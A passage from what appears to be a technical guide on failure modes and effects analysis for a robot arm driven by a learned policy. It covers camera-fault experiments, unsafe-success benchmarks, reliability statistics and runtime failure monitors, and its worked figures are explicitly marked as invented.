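A broken jar could kill someone if enough unlikely events followed, so the team also needs a rule for how far to trace effects. One workable rule is to rate the failure by the worst outcome that is plausible given the measured speeds, forces and positions, assuming that alarms and stop buttons fail. Fixed features such as the height of the shelf can lower the rating because, unlike alarms and stop buttons, they don't have to activate at the right moment.

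### What two policies did with a faulty camera

When a sensor fails, the robot's movement depends on how the policy responds. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two VLAs, Physical Intelligence's π₀.₅ and NVIDIA's GR00T. Each controlled a simulated arm that, like the example robot, had a scene camera and a wrist camera.

The team either blacked out one camera's feed or froze it on the image from the moment the fault began. The fault started either at the beginning of the run or shortly after the gripper closed. The team also trained a version of each model without readings of the arm's own position.

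Each combination had 150 episodes, covering ten tasks with 15 starting arrangements each. An episode counted as displacing an object if something other than the target moved more than 2 cm, and as having sustained high force if a contact exceeded 100 N for about a quarter of a second. The table shows the results for π₀.₅ with position readings and a faulty wrist camera.

| Wrist camera | Success | Another object displaced | Sustained high force | Joint over its speed limit | Target dropped |
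|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 95.3% | 1.3–2.0% | 0% | 0% | 1.3% |
| Black from the start | 21.3% | 5.3% | 0% | 0% | not reported |
| Frozen from the start | 0% | 42.7% | 36.0% | 38.0% | not reported |
| Black after gripper closed | 77.3% | 2.0% | 0% | 0% | 4.0% |
| Frozen after gripper closed | 69.3% | 5.3% | 2.0% | 6.7% | 2.0% |

When the fault was present from the start, most runs failed with either a black or a frozen camera image, but the frozen image led to far more disturbance. GR00T showed the same pattern. It succeeded in 8.0% of episodes with a black wrist image and in none with a frozen one. A joint exceeded its speed limit in 3.3% of episodes with the black image and 82.0% with the frozen one.

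In the first 105 steps, or about five seconds, the arm running π₀.₅ displaced another object in 23.3% of episodes with the frozen image and 2.0% with the black one. Failed runs last longer than successful ones, which gives the arm more chances to hit something, but that does not explain a difference this early in the run.

For the force result, the simulator recorded the largest force anywhere on the robot, including where the arm pressed against itself, and the team did not record which contact produced it. The 36% is therefore not an estimate of how often the arm would press hard on a person.

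When the image froze, the policy's commands pointed in almost the same direction as in a normal run for the first second, but after two and a half to four seconds the directions were almost unrelated. This is probably because the arm moves while the image does not, so the policy keeps commanding movement towards an object that the gripper has already reached. The commands look normal for the first second, which may give a stale-image alarm time to act.

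The timing of the fault changed which camera mattered. When the fault came after the gripper had closed, π₀.₅ still succeeded in most runs with a faulty wrist camera, but a frozen scene camera cut its success to 6.7%. Suh and colleagues also conclude that a black wrist image causes more drops than a frozen one. For π₀.₅ with position readings, there were six drops with the black image and three with the frozen one, too few to establish a difference. The evidence is much stronger for the policies without position readings. With the black image, π₀.₅ dropped the object in 28.7% of episodes and GR00T in 42.7%, compared with 6.7% for both with the frozen image.

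When the team hid the objects from the wrist camera alone, the success rate fell to between 0% and 2.7%, even though the scene camera still showed them.

The team then ran π₀.₅ on a real WidowX arm that had to put a block in a bowl, with ten trials per condition. When given position readings, the policy succeeded in all ten trials with working cameras, nine with a black scene image and five with a frozen one. It failed every time with either wrist camera fault. In two of the successes with the black scene image, the robot touched something it should not have. The trials support the finding that the wrist camera is critical. Frozen images had brought the arm closer to its joint limits in simulation, but they did not do so consistently on the real arm. All faults were present from the start, so the team did not test faults that begin after the robot has grasped the block.

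The rates do not transfer between robots or tasks, since π₀.₅ with a black scene image succeeded in 23.3% of the simulated runs but nine of the ten real ones. The differences between faults are more useful to an analyst. A single "wrist camera faulty" row would cover both an arm that mostly misses its target and one that pushes objects around, so the worksheet needs separate rows for black and frozen images, and for faults before and after grasping.

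### Repairs that restored success

Suh and colleagues tried two repairs. The first was to retrain π₀.₅ with one camera's images blacked out in 20% of the training samples. For the version without position readings, training with black wrist images raised success under that fault from 0% to 56%, but it also raised the share of steps with unintended contact from 0.4% to 3.5%. Much of this increase came from the arm performing the task again, since the contact rate with working cameras was 2.3%, but the repaired policy still exceeded that rate. When the wrist image was frozen instead, the same training raised contact from 5.9% to 10.0% of steps without restoring success at all.

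The second repair needed no retraining. When the software detected a black or repeated image, it replaced the policy's internal representation of that image with an average over normal images. With a black scene camera, success rose from 22.7% to 64.7%, but the share of episodes with a displaced object also rose, from 6.7% to 13.3%. With a wrist camera frozen from the start, successes rose from 0 to 39 of 150, but when the wrist camera froze around the time of grasping, they fell from 103 to 71. An engineer who adds such a repair therefore has to repeat the trials behind every effect entry that the repair could change, including entries for faults it was not meant to address.

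### Runs that succeed unsafely

Policies can also complete a task dangerously even when every part of the robot works. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checked ordinary benchmark runs against physical limits, including 200 N for contact force, 5 mm for movement of nearby objects and 15° for tilt of a carried object. Fifteen policies succeeded in more than 90% of runs on the LIBERO tasks, yet each broke at least one limit in 18% to 28% of runs. On RoboCasa-365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of successful runs broke at least one limit.

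These percentages include trivial events, because moving a salt shaker 6 mm makes a run unsafe just as a 500 N blow does. Fan and colleagues therefore also measure how far a run exceeds each limit:

depth = min(1, excess over the limit / gap between the limit and a severe value)

The severe value for contact is 400 N, so a contact of 201 N scores 0.005, one of 300 N scores 0.5 and one of 500 N scores 1. A run's score is its worst depth. The score is useful for comparing runs, but it cannot replace the severity column, because pushing an object 10 mm also scores 1. The simulated scenes contain no people, and the simulator smooths out brief impacts.

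Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety-VLA*, built 66 simulated scenes around hazards such as hot cookware and narrow gaps, and sorted each run into one of four outcomes.

| Policy | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 42% | 6% | 37% | 15% |
| RDT | 30% | 10% | 34% | 26% |
| DP | 24% | 10% | 34% | 32% |
| ACT | 20% | 12% | 31% | 37% |

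The share of successes that were unsafe ranged from 12.5% for OpenVLA-OFT to 37.5% for ACT. Among failures, 54% were unsafe for ACT and 29% for OpenVLA-OFT. An analyst therefore cannot assume that a weak policy will fail by doing nothing.

Lyu and colleagues conclude that stronger policies are generally safer, but give full results for only four policies. In kitchen tests by Fan and colleagues, however, success ranged from 43.1% to 81.9% among five policies tested on the same starting conditions, while the share of safe runs stayed between 48.9% and 52.0%. On one task, every successful run of every policy broke a limit, so in some cases the task or the limit may need changing instead of the policy.

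On the example robot, the limits that the team programs into its tests should include one on contact force.

### Reducing the harm of a failure

Safety measurements can also help with training. Fan and colleagues retrained π₀.₅ on pairs of successful runs, with one safe and one unsafe run in each pair, and the share of safe runs rose from 85.0% to 90.8% on average. The success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%.

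Some failures will happen anyway, and a robot can move so that they do less damage. Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues (2026), in *Failing Gracefully*, assume that a failure has occurred and define its impact as

impact = P(harmful contact | failure) × severity

The planner adds up the impact along a path and weighs the total against the length of the movement. It estimates the probability that a dropped object will hit something below as the fraction of the object's area that overlaps that thing when viewed from above. If half of a jar's area is over the worker's foot, the estimate is 0.5. Multiplying this by a severity of 10 gives an impact of 5 at that point.

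The test used four paths for a simulated arm, with severities set by hand at 10 or 2. Each path was run 60 times with a 25% chance of dropping the object on each run, or about 15 drops per path.

| Path | Movement cost | Predicted harm | Total cost | Observed harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.567 | 0.347 | 1.914 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 1.280 | 0.430 | 1.710 | 5.60 |
| 3 | 1.359 | 0.363 | 1.722 | 0.40 |
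| 4 | 1.958 | 0.236 | 2.194 | 0.27 |

The method correctly identified the safest and most harmful paths, but it reversed the order of paths 1 and 3. Total cost is also a poor guide here because it favours path 2, which caused 14 times as much observed harm as path 3 for almost the same cost.

One possible reason is that the overlap calculation ignores sideways movement. A jar moving sideways at 0.25 m/s when it is released from a height of 90 cm travels another 11 cm sideways before it lands, enough to hit a foot that was not underneath it when it was released. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their model is too simple for realistic predictions.

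The VLA on the example robot does not score possible paths, so the team has to reduce the harm through the layout and the ordinary controller. They can move the crate so that the jars never pass over where the worker stands. Lowering the shelf from 90 cm to 45 cm would halve the energy of a falling jar. Wide, soft finger pads spread the force on a trapped hand, and a plastic coating holds broken glass together.

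### Rows for the wrist camera

The team can now test both wrist-camera faults on the example robot, using plastic jars and a padded dummy hand. The entries below are invented, and each column covers 20 trials.

| Worksheet entry | Frozen from the start | Frozen after grasping | Black from the start | Black after grasping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Camera software stops sending new images | Same | Cable comes loose or something covers the lens | Same |
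| Local effect | Policy receives an old image of the crate | Policy receives an old image of the held jar | Policy receives a black image | Policy receives a black image |
| Next level | Gripper keeps pushing down after touching a jar (8 of 20) | Arm carries the jar too far and hits a standing jar (3 of 20) | Gripper closes above the jars and picks up nothing (15 of 20) | Gripper opens on the way to the shelf (2 of 20) |
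| End effect | Gripper crushes a hand against a jar | Standing jar falls on the worker's foot | Fingers pinch a hand, within the measured contact limits | Held jar falls on the worker's foot |
| Severity | Critical | Critical | Marginal | Critical |
| What limits the harm | Cap on the arm's downward force | Catch tray and a raised shelf edge | Soft finger pads | Catch tray and a lower carrying height |

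The trial counts describe what happens after the camera fails. To rank the failure, the analyst also needs to know how often the camera fails. The marginal rating depends on the gripper's measured force, so anyone who fits a stronger gripper would need to repeat the measurement. The list of measures does not include cutting the motor power because, with some grippers, this could make the arm drop the jar.

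A single row for "wrist camera faulty" would also have been rated critical, but a reader might have chosen the catch tray as the control, which doesn't help when a hand is trapped in the crate.

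## Estimating frequency and ranking failure modes

The frequency column is still blank in every row for the jar-moving arm's policy. For relay K1, the analyst can look up a failure rate. *Guideline for Failure Modes and Effects Analysis and Risk Assessment* (Lindsey, 2024), a handbook from NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, tells analysts to use databooks of part failures, reliability software, or engineering judgement based on past performance.

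No databook could list a single failure rate for the policy, because the rate also depends on where the robot works. Kress-Gazit and colleagues found overall success rates of 72% and 80% for two shirt-folding policies. Both succeeded every time from three of the five starting arrangements and mostly failed from a fourth. Either policy would mostly fail in a laundry where shirts always arrive in the fourth arrangement, but might never fail in one that uses only the first three.

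### Multiplying two rates

The analyst can instead estimate two quantities separately and multiply them:

failure frequency = how often the triggering condition occurs × how often the policy fails when it does

In one row, used here as an example with invented figures, the gripper touches a standing jar on its way back from the shelf. The trigger is a scene camera turned by 4° combined with jars 4 cm apart. A passing crate knocks the camera out of line about once in 200 shifts, and two shifts pass before anyone straightens it, so the camera is turned in 1% of cycles. Photographs of the shelf show jars this close together in 10% of cycles. In trials on the real arm with both conditions present, the gripper hit a jar in 7 of 20 runs, or 35%.

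0.01 × 0.10 × 0.35 = 0.00035 per cycle

With 600 cycles in a shift, that is 0.21 hits per shift on average. But a shift with a turned camera would have about 21 hits, and the other shifts would have none from this cause.

Few of these hits would injure anyone. If one hit in ten knocks a jar off the shelf, and the worker's foot is below the edge 1% of the time, a jar lands on a foot about once in 4,800 shifts. The product of these two probabilities serves as β in the criticality formula.

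Each factor can be badly wrong. A result of 7 in 20 is compatible with true failure probabilities from about 15% to 59%, which would give between 0.09 and 0.36 hits per shift. The camera estimate could be ten times too low if nobody records when the camera moves. Multiplying 1% by 10% assumes that the two conditions are independent. If busy deliveries both knock the camera and crowd the shelf, the two conditions could coincide in as many as 1% of cycles instead of 0.1%.

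The product covers only the triggers the analyst knows about. The row also contains the entry "other causes, not identified", and the team has to run the arm under ordinary working conditions and count failures to bound how often those causes occur.

### What a run of clean trials shows

Suppose the arm completes 300 such trials without once opening its gripper too soon. If the true probability of this failure is p per cycle, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

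p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If the true probability were higher than this limit, the chance of seeing no failures would be below 5%. The shortcut 3/n works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 20 trials, the exact limit is 13.9% and the shortcut gives 15%; for 300 trials, the figures are 0.99% and 1%. After 300 trials without a failure, the arm could still open its gripper too soon in up to 1% of cycles, or 6 times in a 600-cycle shift. One failure in the 300 trials would raise the limit to about 4.7/n, and two would raise it to about 6.3/n.

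The formula assumes that the trials are independent, use one version of the policy, and sample the operating conditions in realistic proportions. Trials run close together can't do this for conditions that rarely change. Three hundred trials in one afternoon amount to a single observation of the camera's position, so the analyst should calculate the failure rate due to a turned camera separately and add it to the limit.

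Staged trials give a much tighter limit on the failure rate when a failure can happen only in a particular situation, such as the arm failing to stop for a hand in the crate. Suppose, with invented figures, that a worker reaches in twice per shift and the arm stops in all 60 trials with a dummy hand. The limit is then 4.9% per reach, or about 0.1 failures per shift. For a failure that could happen in any cycle, 60 ordinary cycles without a failure would leave a limit of about 29 per shift. The dummy hand has to vary as much as real hands do, including gloves, sleeves and different speeds.

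### The distance to a safety function's failure rate

ISO 13849-1, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, grades safety functions, such as a robot arm's stop circuit, by how often they fail dangerously. Performance level d requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. Supporting that figure by testing alone would take about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, or about 342 years for one robot running day and night.

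If a shift lasts eight hours, the arm completes 75 cycles an hour. The 300 failure-free trials then put the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.75 an hour, about 750,000 times the allowed rate. Staging trials with the dummy hand reduces the number needed, but the team would still have to run about 750,000 without a failure.

A fleet of 100 arms could collect 3 million hours in under three and a half years if the policy stayed the same. If the developer retrains it every three months, each version accumulates only about 219,000 hours. Even with no failures in that time, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 14 times too high.

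This argument is older than learned policies. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli concluded that ordinary statistical methods need an impractical amount of testing when lives depend on the software. They found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate the trend in failures as engineers remove faults, do not avoid the need for so much testing. Littlewood and Strigini made a similar case the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood writes that the levels of reliability that can be scientifically justified are "relatively modest".

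The arithmetic applies to any system that an assessor judges only by its test record. It does not determine whether other evidence could reduce the testing needed.

### Starting from prior evidence

Bayesian inference combines test results with a prior, which is a probability distribution that describes what the assessor believed before the tests. The choice of prior matters a great deal when there are few or no failures. A uniform prior treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n clean trials, it gives the chance of m more clean ones as

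(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After 300 clean cycles, the arm would have a 33% chance of getting through the next 600 without a failure.

The uniform prior builds a lot of optimism into reliability predictions, even though it seems neutral. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculated how many demands (occasions on which a program has to act) the program must handle correctly to support a 99% chance of handling the next 46. With the uniform prior, it must handle 4,602. They then kept only a few of that prior's properties, such as the 99.99% probability that the program fails more often than once in 10,000 demands. When they used the prior with those properties that gives the most pessimistic prediction, the required number rose to 46,861.

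This approach is called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the mathematics fills in the rest as pessimistically as possible. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied it to self-driving cars. In their version, the assessor has a prior confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε. The assessor wants to claim that the rate is no higher than p, where p is a looser limit than ε. For n clean trials, their result reduces to

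confidence in the claim = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The table applies this to the limit of one failure in a million hours, with a goal ten times stricter and a required confidence of 95%. The prior confidences are invented.

| Prior confidence that the goal is met | Clean hours needed | Robot-years |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.83 million | 95 |
| 80% | 1.73 million | 198 |
| 50% | 3.27 million | 373 |
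| Ordinary statistical test, no prior | 3.00 million | 342 |

An assessor who is already 90% sure that the robot meets the goal needs less than a third of the testing that the ordinary method requires, while one who is 50% sure needs slightly more than the ordinary method requires. The comparison is rough because the two methods define confidence differently. The ordinary method's confidence is based on how unlikely a test record without failures would be if the robot were unsafe, while the Bayesian method's is the probability that the robot is safe.

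The saving depends on having good grounds for the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these could come from safety subsystems that do a simple job without machine learning, such as bringing a car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify them by conventional means. On the example robot, that would be the stop circuit or a speed limit in the motor controller. Nobody has comparable grounds for believing that the VLA errs less than once in ten million hours. The prior therefore helps only with failures that the verified part can prevent, and a speed limit cannot prevent the gripper from opening at the wrong time.

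The basic method also requires that the system and its conditions of use stay the same. Zhao and colleagues extend it to updated systems when the assessor can justify some belief about how the new failure rate relates to the old one. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also predicts that prior confidence will reduce testing to a feasible level in some cases, but it counts only tests on the same version of the software.

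Testing can be futile without enough prior confidence. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) studied tests whose outcomes may be related from one to the next. They found that if the assessor starts with too little confidence, favourable results eventually lower it. In some scenarios, a clean record supports less confidence than a record with a few failures. One possible explanation is that a long run of successes may mean the tests were so alike that they repeated one another.

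Under any of these methods, a failure during testing increases the amount of testing required. In Salako and Muhammad's calculation, one failure raises the required total from 4,602 demands to 9,229 with the uniform prior, and from 46,861 to 52,320 with the conservative one. A second failure raises the conservative total to 75,760. For cars, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) assumed 43 deaths during testing and found that the conservative method then needed 10 to 20 times as many miles as the alternatives.

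After a failure, a team may want to fix the fault and restart the count. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work by Littlewood and Wright showing that it is more cautious to keep the whole record, including the failure, and assume the fix changed nothing. For a learned policy, even that assumption may be too optimistic, because retraining can introduce new errors while removing the old one. The team should run a full set of new trials and keep the old failure in the worksheet.

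### Replacing some real trials with simulated ones

Simulated trials are cheap, but a simulator's errors bias the result. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use a small number of real trials to measure and correct that bias. Their method, SureSim, works as follows:

1. The team draws a large set of situations and simulates all of them.
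2. It picks some of the situations at random and also runs those on the real robot.
3. It subtracts the simulated score from the real score in each pair and averages the differences.
4. It adds this average to the mean score of all the simulations.

In an invented example, a robot arm succeeds in 80% of 60 real trials and in 90% of simulations of the same 60 situations, so the correction is −10 points. If the simulated arm succeeds in 88% of 2,000 situations, the estimate for the real arm is 78%. SureSim also calculates a confidence interval around the estimate.

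Badithela and colleagues tested two policies on a real arm that picked up toy kitchen items and other objects. Each result below is an average over repeated draws of 60 paired trials.

| Policy and test | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 0.72 | More than 25% |
| π₀, four starting positions | 0.59 | More than 20% |
| π₀, three easier starting positions | −0.05 | None |

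With a 25% saving, 60 real trials give as narrow an interval as 80 would without simulation. The method helps only if the differences between real and simulated scores vary less than the real scores do. If real and simulated scores have the same spread, their correlation must be above 0.5. To raise the correlation, the team used the same random seed for real and simulated trials and averaged each simulated result over 20 slightly shifted starting positions.

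The guarantee behind the interval assumes that all the situations come from one distribution. In the experiments, the extra simulated objects came from a different collection than the real ones. The team removed simulated objects with no real counterpart, which made the two collections similar but not identical.

The savings are useful for estimating average performance but do little for rare failures. With the diffusion policy, SureSim reduced the width of the interval from 0.187 to 0.16, on a scale where 1 is complete success. An interval that wide cannot distinguish a policy that drops one jar in a hundred from one that drops one in ten thousand. More simulation does not solve this, because the 60 real trials limit how precisely the team can measure the correction.

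### Why multiplying ratings misleads

Teams that rank failures by risk priority number multiply the severity, frequency and detection ratings, then deal with the failures with the highest numbers first. On the common scale from 1 to 10, a high detection rating means the failure is hard to notice in time.

Ranking failures by the product of their ratings for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection can put a nuisance ahead of a failure that could kill someone. A potentially fatal failure that is rare and easy to notice might score 10 × 2 × 2 = 40, while a nuisance that happens fairly often and is harder to notice might score 3 × 5 × 4 = 60.

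The ratings are ranks, so they show which of two failures is worse but not by how much, and a severity of 10 is not twice as bad as a 5. The choice of numbers is arbitrary, so it shouldn't affect how failures are ranked. But if the team renumbered the top severity category from 10 to 20, the categories would stay in the same order, while the possible death would score 80 and move ahead of the nuisance.

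Lindsey multiplies ratings from 1 to 5 but also allows a likelihood of 0 for failures with a probability of 0.1% or less over the mission, which makes the product 0 even if the failure would kill someone. The handbook reduces this problem by choosing critical items by failure type, which reflects the worst consequence, instead of by the product. Low likelihood ratings are also hard to justify for a policy. If the upper limit on early releases is 1% per cycle, the chance of at least one in a 600-cycle shift could be as high as 99.8%, which is in the handbook's top band.

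In 2019, the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG) and its German counterpart, the VDA, replaced the risk priority number with action priority tables. The team looks up each combination of ratings to find a high, medium or low priority for action. The tables give the most weight to severity, then frequency, then detection. This improves on multiplication, but it doesn't always put severe harm first. The possibly fatal failure and the nuisance above both get a low priority, because the tables rely on the team's ratings of the fatal failure as rare and easy to notice.

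Ranking failure modes by severity first is safer when the frequency and detection ratings rest on weak evidence, because a favourable rating on either cannot move a failure mode into a lower severity category. The team sorts the rows by severity and then, within each category, by the upper limit on how often the failure could injure someone.

### Ranking the example robot's rows

The next table applies this rule to five rows, using invented test results. The limit for the hand in the crate comes from the 60 staged trials, and the other limits come from 300 ordinary trials. The third row includes the 0.21 hits per shift from the turned camera.

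| Failure mode | Severity | Failures in trials | Most failures per shift | Share that injure someone | Most injuries per shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm does not stop for a hand in the crate | Critical | 0 of 60 | 0.1 | 100% | 0.1 |
| Gripper opens before the jar's whole base is over the shelf | Critical | 0 of 300 | 6 | 1% | 0.06 |
| Gripper touches a standing jar on its way back | Critical | 0 of 300 | 6.2 | 0.1% | 0.006 |
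| Gripper closes above the jars and picks up nothing | Marginal | 2 of 300 | 13 | 0.3% | 0.04 |
| Arm leaves a jar 2 cm out of place | Minor | 12 of 300 | 38 | None | None |

The first limit does not predict a crushed hand every ten shifts. It means that the trials have not ruled out that rate.

If a team had rated the same rows from 1 to 10 by judgement before any of these trials, the other two methods would give a very different order.

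| Failure mode | Severity × frequency × detection | Action priority | Severity-first rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand in the crate | 8 × 2 × 3 = 48 | Low | 1 |
| Gripper opens too soon | 8 × 3 × 3 = 72 | Low | 2 |
| Gripper touches a standing jar | 8 × 4 × 3 = 96 | Medium | 3 |
| Gripper picks up nothing | 4 × 7 × 5 = 140 | Medium | 4 |
| Jar out of place | 2 × 9 × 6 = 108 | Medium | 5 |

Both of the other methods rank a misplaced jar above a crushed hand because the team gave the hand a frequency rating of 2, based on what it expected rather than what it has measured. If the team based that rating on the upper limit instead, it would rise to 6 and the action priority would change from low to high. The product would rise to 144, just above that of the empty gripper.

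When a robot handles glass beside a person, a large share of its failure modes will be critical, so severity-first ranking leaves most of the ordering to the second sorting step. That step relies on estimates such as how often a foot is under the shelf. A strict severity order could also delay work on a frequent minor injury while the team studies a severe but unlikely one.

The rank shows which risks need the most attention, but the team doesn't have to address them in that order. Bolting the scene camera to the wall takes a few minutes and removes the only known trigger in the third row, so it needn't wait for the first two. The second row needs more ordinary cycles, and 3,000 clean ones would reduce its limit to 0.6 failures per shift. For the hand in the crate, even 600 clean staged trials would leave a limit of one failure in a hundred shifts, so that row needs a safeguard that works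 when the policy does not stop.

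## Judging whether a failure would be detected in time

A runtime monitor is one candidate safeguard for the row about a hand in the crate. It watches the jar-moving arm's policy as it runs and can raise an alarm or trigger a stop.

Detecting a failure of relay K1 at the next start is soon enough, because K2 still cuts the power in the meantime. A policy error can injure someone within a second, so for the policy, the detection column should give the probability that an alarm comes early enough for a response to prevent the effect.

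### Time to detect and time to harm

Suppose the arm moves at 0.5 m/s towards a hand 0.4 m away (all figures in this example are invented). The monitor raises an alarm 0.7 s after the wrong movement begins, and the brakes then take 0.25 s to stop the arm. If the arm slows evenly, it averages half its speed while braking, so the distance it needs is

0.5 × 0.7 + ½ × 0.5 × 0.25 ≈ 0.41 m

The gripper reaches the hand before the arm stops, so the analyst should give the monitor no credit for timely detection in this row, even if it detected every such error in testing. The arm would have slowed to about 0.22 m/s by the time the gripper touched the hand, but that reduction in speed belongs in the effect column.

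At 0.25 m/s, with the same monitor and braking force, the arm would stop within 0.19 m, so a speed limit in the ordinary motor controller could make the monitor useful. At the original speed, if the alarm only sounds a buzzer and the worker takes a second to press the stop button, the arm travels another 0.5 m. If the alarm stops the arm directly but the worker's hand is moving towards it at 1 m/s, the original 0.41 m becomes about 1.36 m.

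Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, apply similar reasoning to mobile robots:

required warning time = reaction time + braking time + safety margin

Three general-purpose vision-language models received 25 recordings of mobile robots, which contained 86 unsafe events. The answer "potentially unsafe" counted as a warning. A warning was actionable if it left at least the required time before the unsafe event, but no more than five seconds beyond that. The table shows two settings of the InternVL model, which received either two or six successive camera images.

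| Images | Actionable | Too early | Too late | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19 | 49 | 11 | 7 |
| 6 | 18 | 51 | 15 | 2 |

With six images, the model gave some warning before 84 of the 86 events, but only 18 warnings were actionable. Including the early warnings, which would also have left time to stop, raises the total to 69. However, a model that labelled every image "potentially unsafe" would have an even higher total. With six images, InternVL classified 54% of the images correctly, whereas labelling every image "safe" would have been right for 72%. Farooq and colleagues ran the models offline, so on a real robot the model's computing time would have to fit within the assumed reaction time.

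### What a monitor can watch

The simplest monitors check sensor data for faults that can be defined exactly. Images from a working camera contain noise, so successive frames are almost never identical. A program can therefore raise an alarm after three identical frames, which takes about 0.1 s at 30 frames per second. That is well within the first second, when the commands in Suh and colleagues' frozen-camera tests still looked normal. Similar checks can find black images and late data. These checks can't detect a wrong movement by the policy when the camera is working.

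Other monitors score how unfamiliar the policy's input is. FAIL-Detect, the method in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), learns only from successful runs, because failures are too varied to collect in advance. In its main version, logpZO, a network converts each observation into a list of numbers that resembles ordinary random noise if the observation is familiar. The score is the sum of the squares of these numbers, and a high score suggests an unfamiliar scene. Such a monitor can raise a false alarm over an unfamiliar tablecloth that the policy can cope with, and it can miss a failure in a familiar room, such as a dropped jar.

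If a policy acts partly at random, a monitor can also sample several actions for the same images and measure how much they disagree. An earlier method called STAC compares successive chunks of actions where they overlap in time. Its original version drew 256 samples at each step, which is slow for a large model. *SAFE* (2025) reports that drawing ten samples instead of one made π₀ take 1.52 times as long and another VLA, π₀-FAST, 2.21 times as long.

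*SAFE* instead uses a classifier whose input is the VLA's internal features, the numbers in its last layer before it produces an action. Training requires both successful and failed runs, with only one label for each whole run. The classifier adds less than a millisecond per step, but because it relies on the policy's own features, it may fail when the policy does.

Finally, a second vision-language model can compare the robot's behaviour with the instruction. Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *I-FailSense*, trained one to recognise when a robot had done the wrong task. To create examples of failure, they paired recordings of successful runs with the wrong instruction, such as "lift the blue block" for a robot that lifts a red one. The model was right 90% of the time on simulated data, half of which were failures, and 74% of the time on real recordings after light further training.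 Because it classifies recorded runs, it could find cycles in the example robot's log where the arm took the wrong jar, but it could not stop them.

### How FIPER combines two scores

Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, combine an unfamiliarity score with a measure of disagreement among actions. Their method, FIPER, works as follows:

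1. **Record successful runs.** The team used 50 for each of three simulated tasks and ten for each of two real ones. The method needs no failed runs.
2. **Score the observations.** A network with random weights stays fixed, while another learns to reproduce its output on observations from the successful runs. The two outputs tend to differ on unfamiliar observations, and the distance between them is the score.
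3. **Score the actions.** The policy generates a batch of proposals for the same observation. For each future time step, the program sorts the proposals into bins and calculates their entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of proposals in each bin. Entropy is low when the proposals fall into a few bins and high when they scatter.
4. **Add up recent scores.** Each score is a total over a short window, so that one odd image is less likely to trigger an alarm.
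5. **Set the thresholds.** The program calculates a threshold for each score from the successful runs.
6. **Require agreement.** The monitor raises an alarm only when both scores exceed their thresholds.

The team uses entropy instead of variance because variance can be high even when every proposed movement is good. For example, half the proposals might pass a jar on the left and half on the right.

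The monitor requires both scores to be high because either one can be high in a successful run. The policy may handle an unfamiliar scene well, and its proposed actions may diverge briefly because the demonstrators did the task in different ways. Both scores are less likely to be high at the same time in a successful run.

The fifth step uses conformal calibration. In its simplest form, the team records the highest score in each of 50 successful runs and sorts the 50 values. If the next successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to fall in any of the 51 places in the order. With the threshold at the 46th value, only five places lie above it, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 5/51, or 9.8%. For M runs and a false-alarm limit δ, the threshold is the value at position

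k = (M + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up

The number of runs also determines how strict the limit can be. With ten runs, the limit cannot be lower than 1/11, or about 9%, and a limit of 1% needs at least 99 runs. Römer and colleagues averaged their results over limits from 1% to 10%, most of which are too strict for the ten runs they used on each real task.

Three kinds of threshold were tested, one constant and two that vary during the run because the scores do. The guarantee covers the constant threshold and the "band", which adds a calibrated margin to the average score at each moment. It does not cover the third, simpler method, which sets the threshold separately at each moment. The alarm times below are averages for detected failures, given as a share of the longest permitted run.

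| Alarm when | Threshold | Failures detected | False alarms in successful runs | Alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores are high | Separate at each moment | 91% | 35% | 0.30 |
| Both scores are high | Band | 72% | 16% | 0.47 |
| Both scores are high | Constant | 59% | 13% | 0.45 |
| Either score is high | Separate at each moment | 100% | 95% | 0.02 |
| Either score is high | Band | 98% | 82% | 0.08 |
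| Either score is high | Constant | 93% | 57% | 0.20 |

FIPER's headline accuracy of 0.78 is the average of the share of failures it detected (91%) and the share of successful runs it did not flag (65%). These figures come from the threshold without a guarantee. The team also chose the window length and threshold type that worked best in the test environments, so the figures may be somewhat optimistic.

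Even the thresholds with a guarantee produced false alarms in 13% to 16% of successful runs, although the requested limits averaged 5.5%. This is probably because the tests included changes, such as different block sizes, that the guarantee does not cover. The team also used the same runs to train the unfamiliarity score and to calibrate it, while the guarantee strictly requires separate runs.

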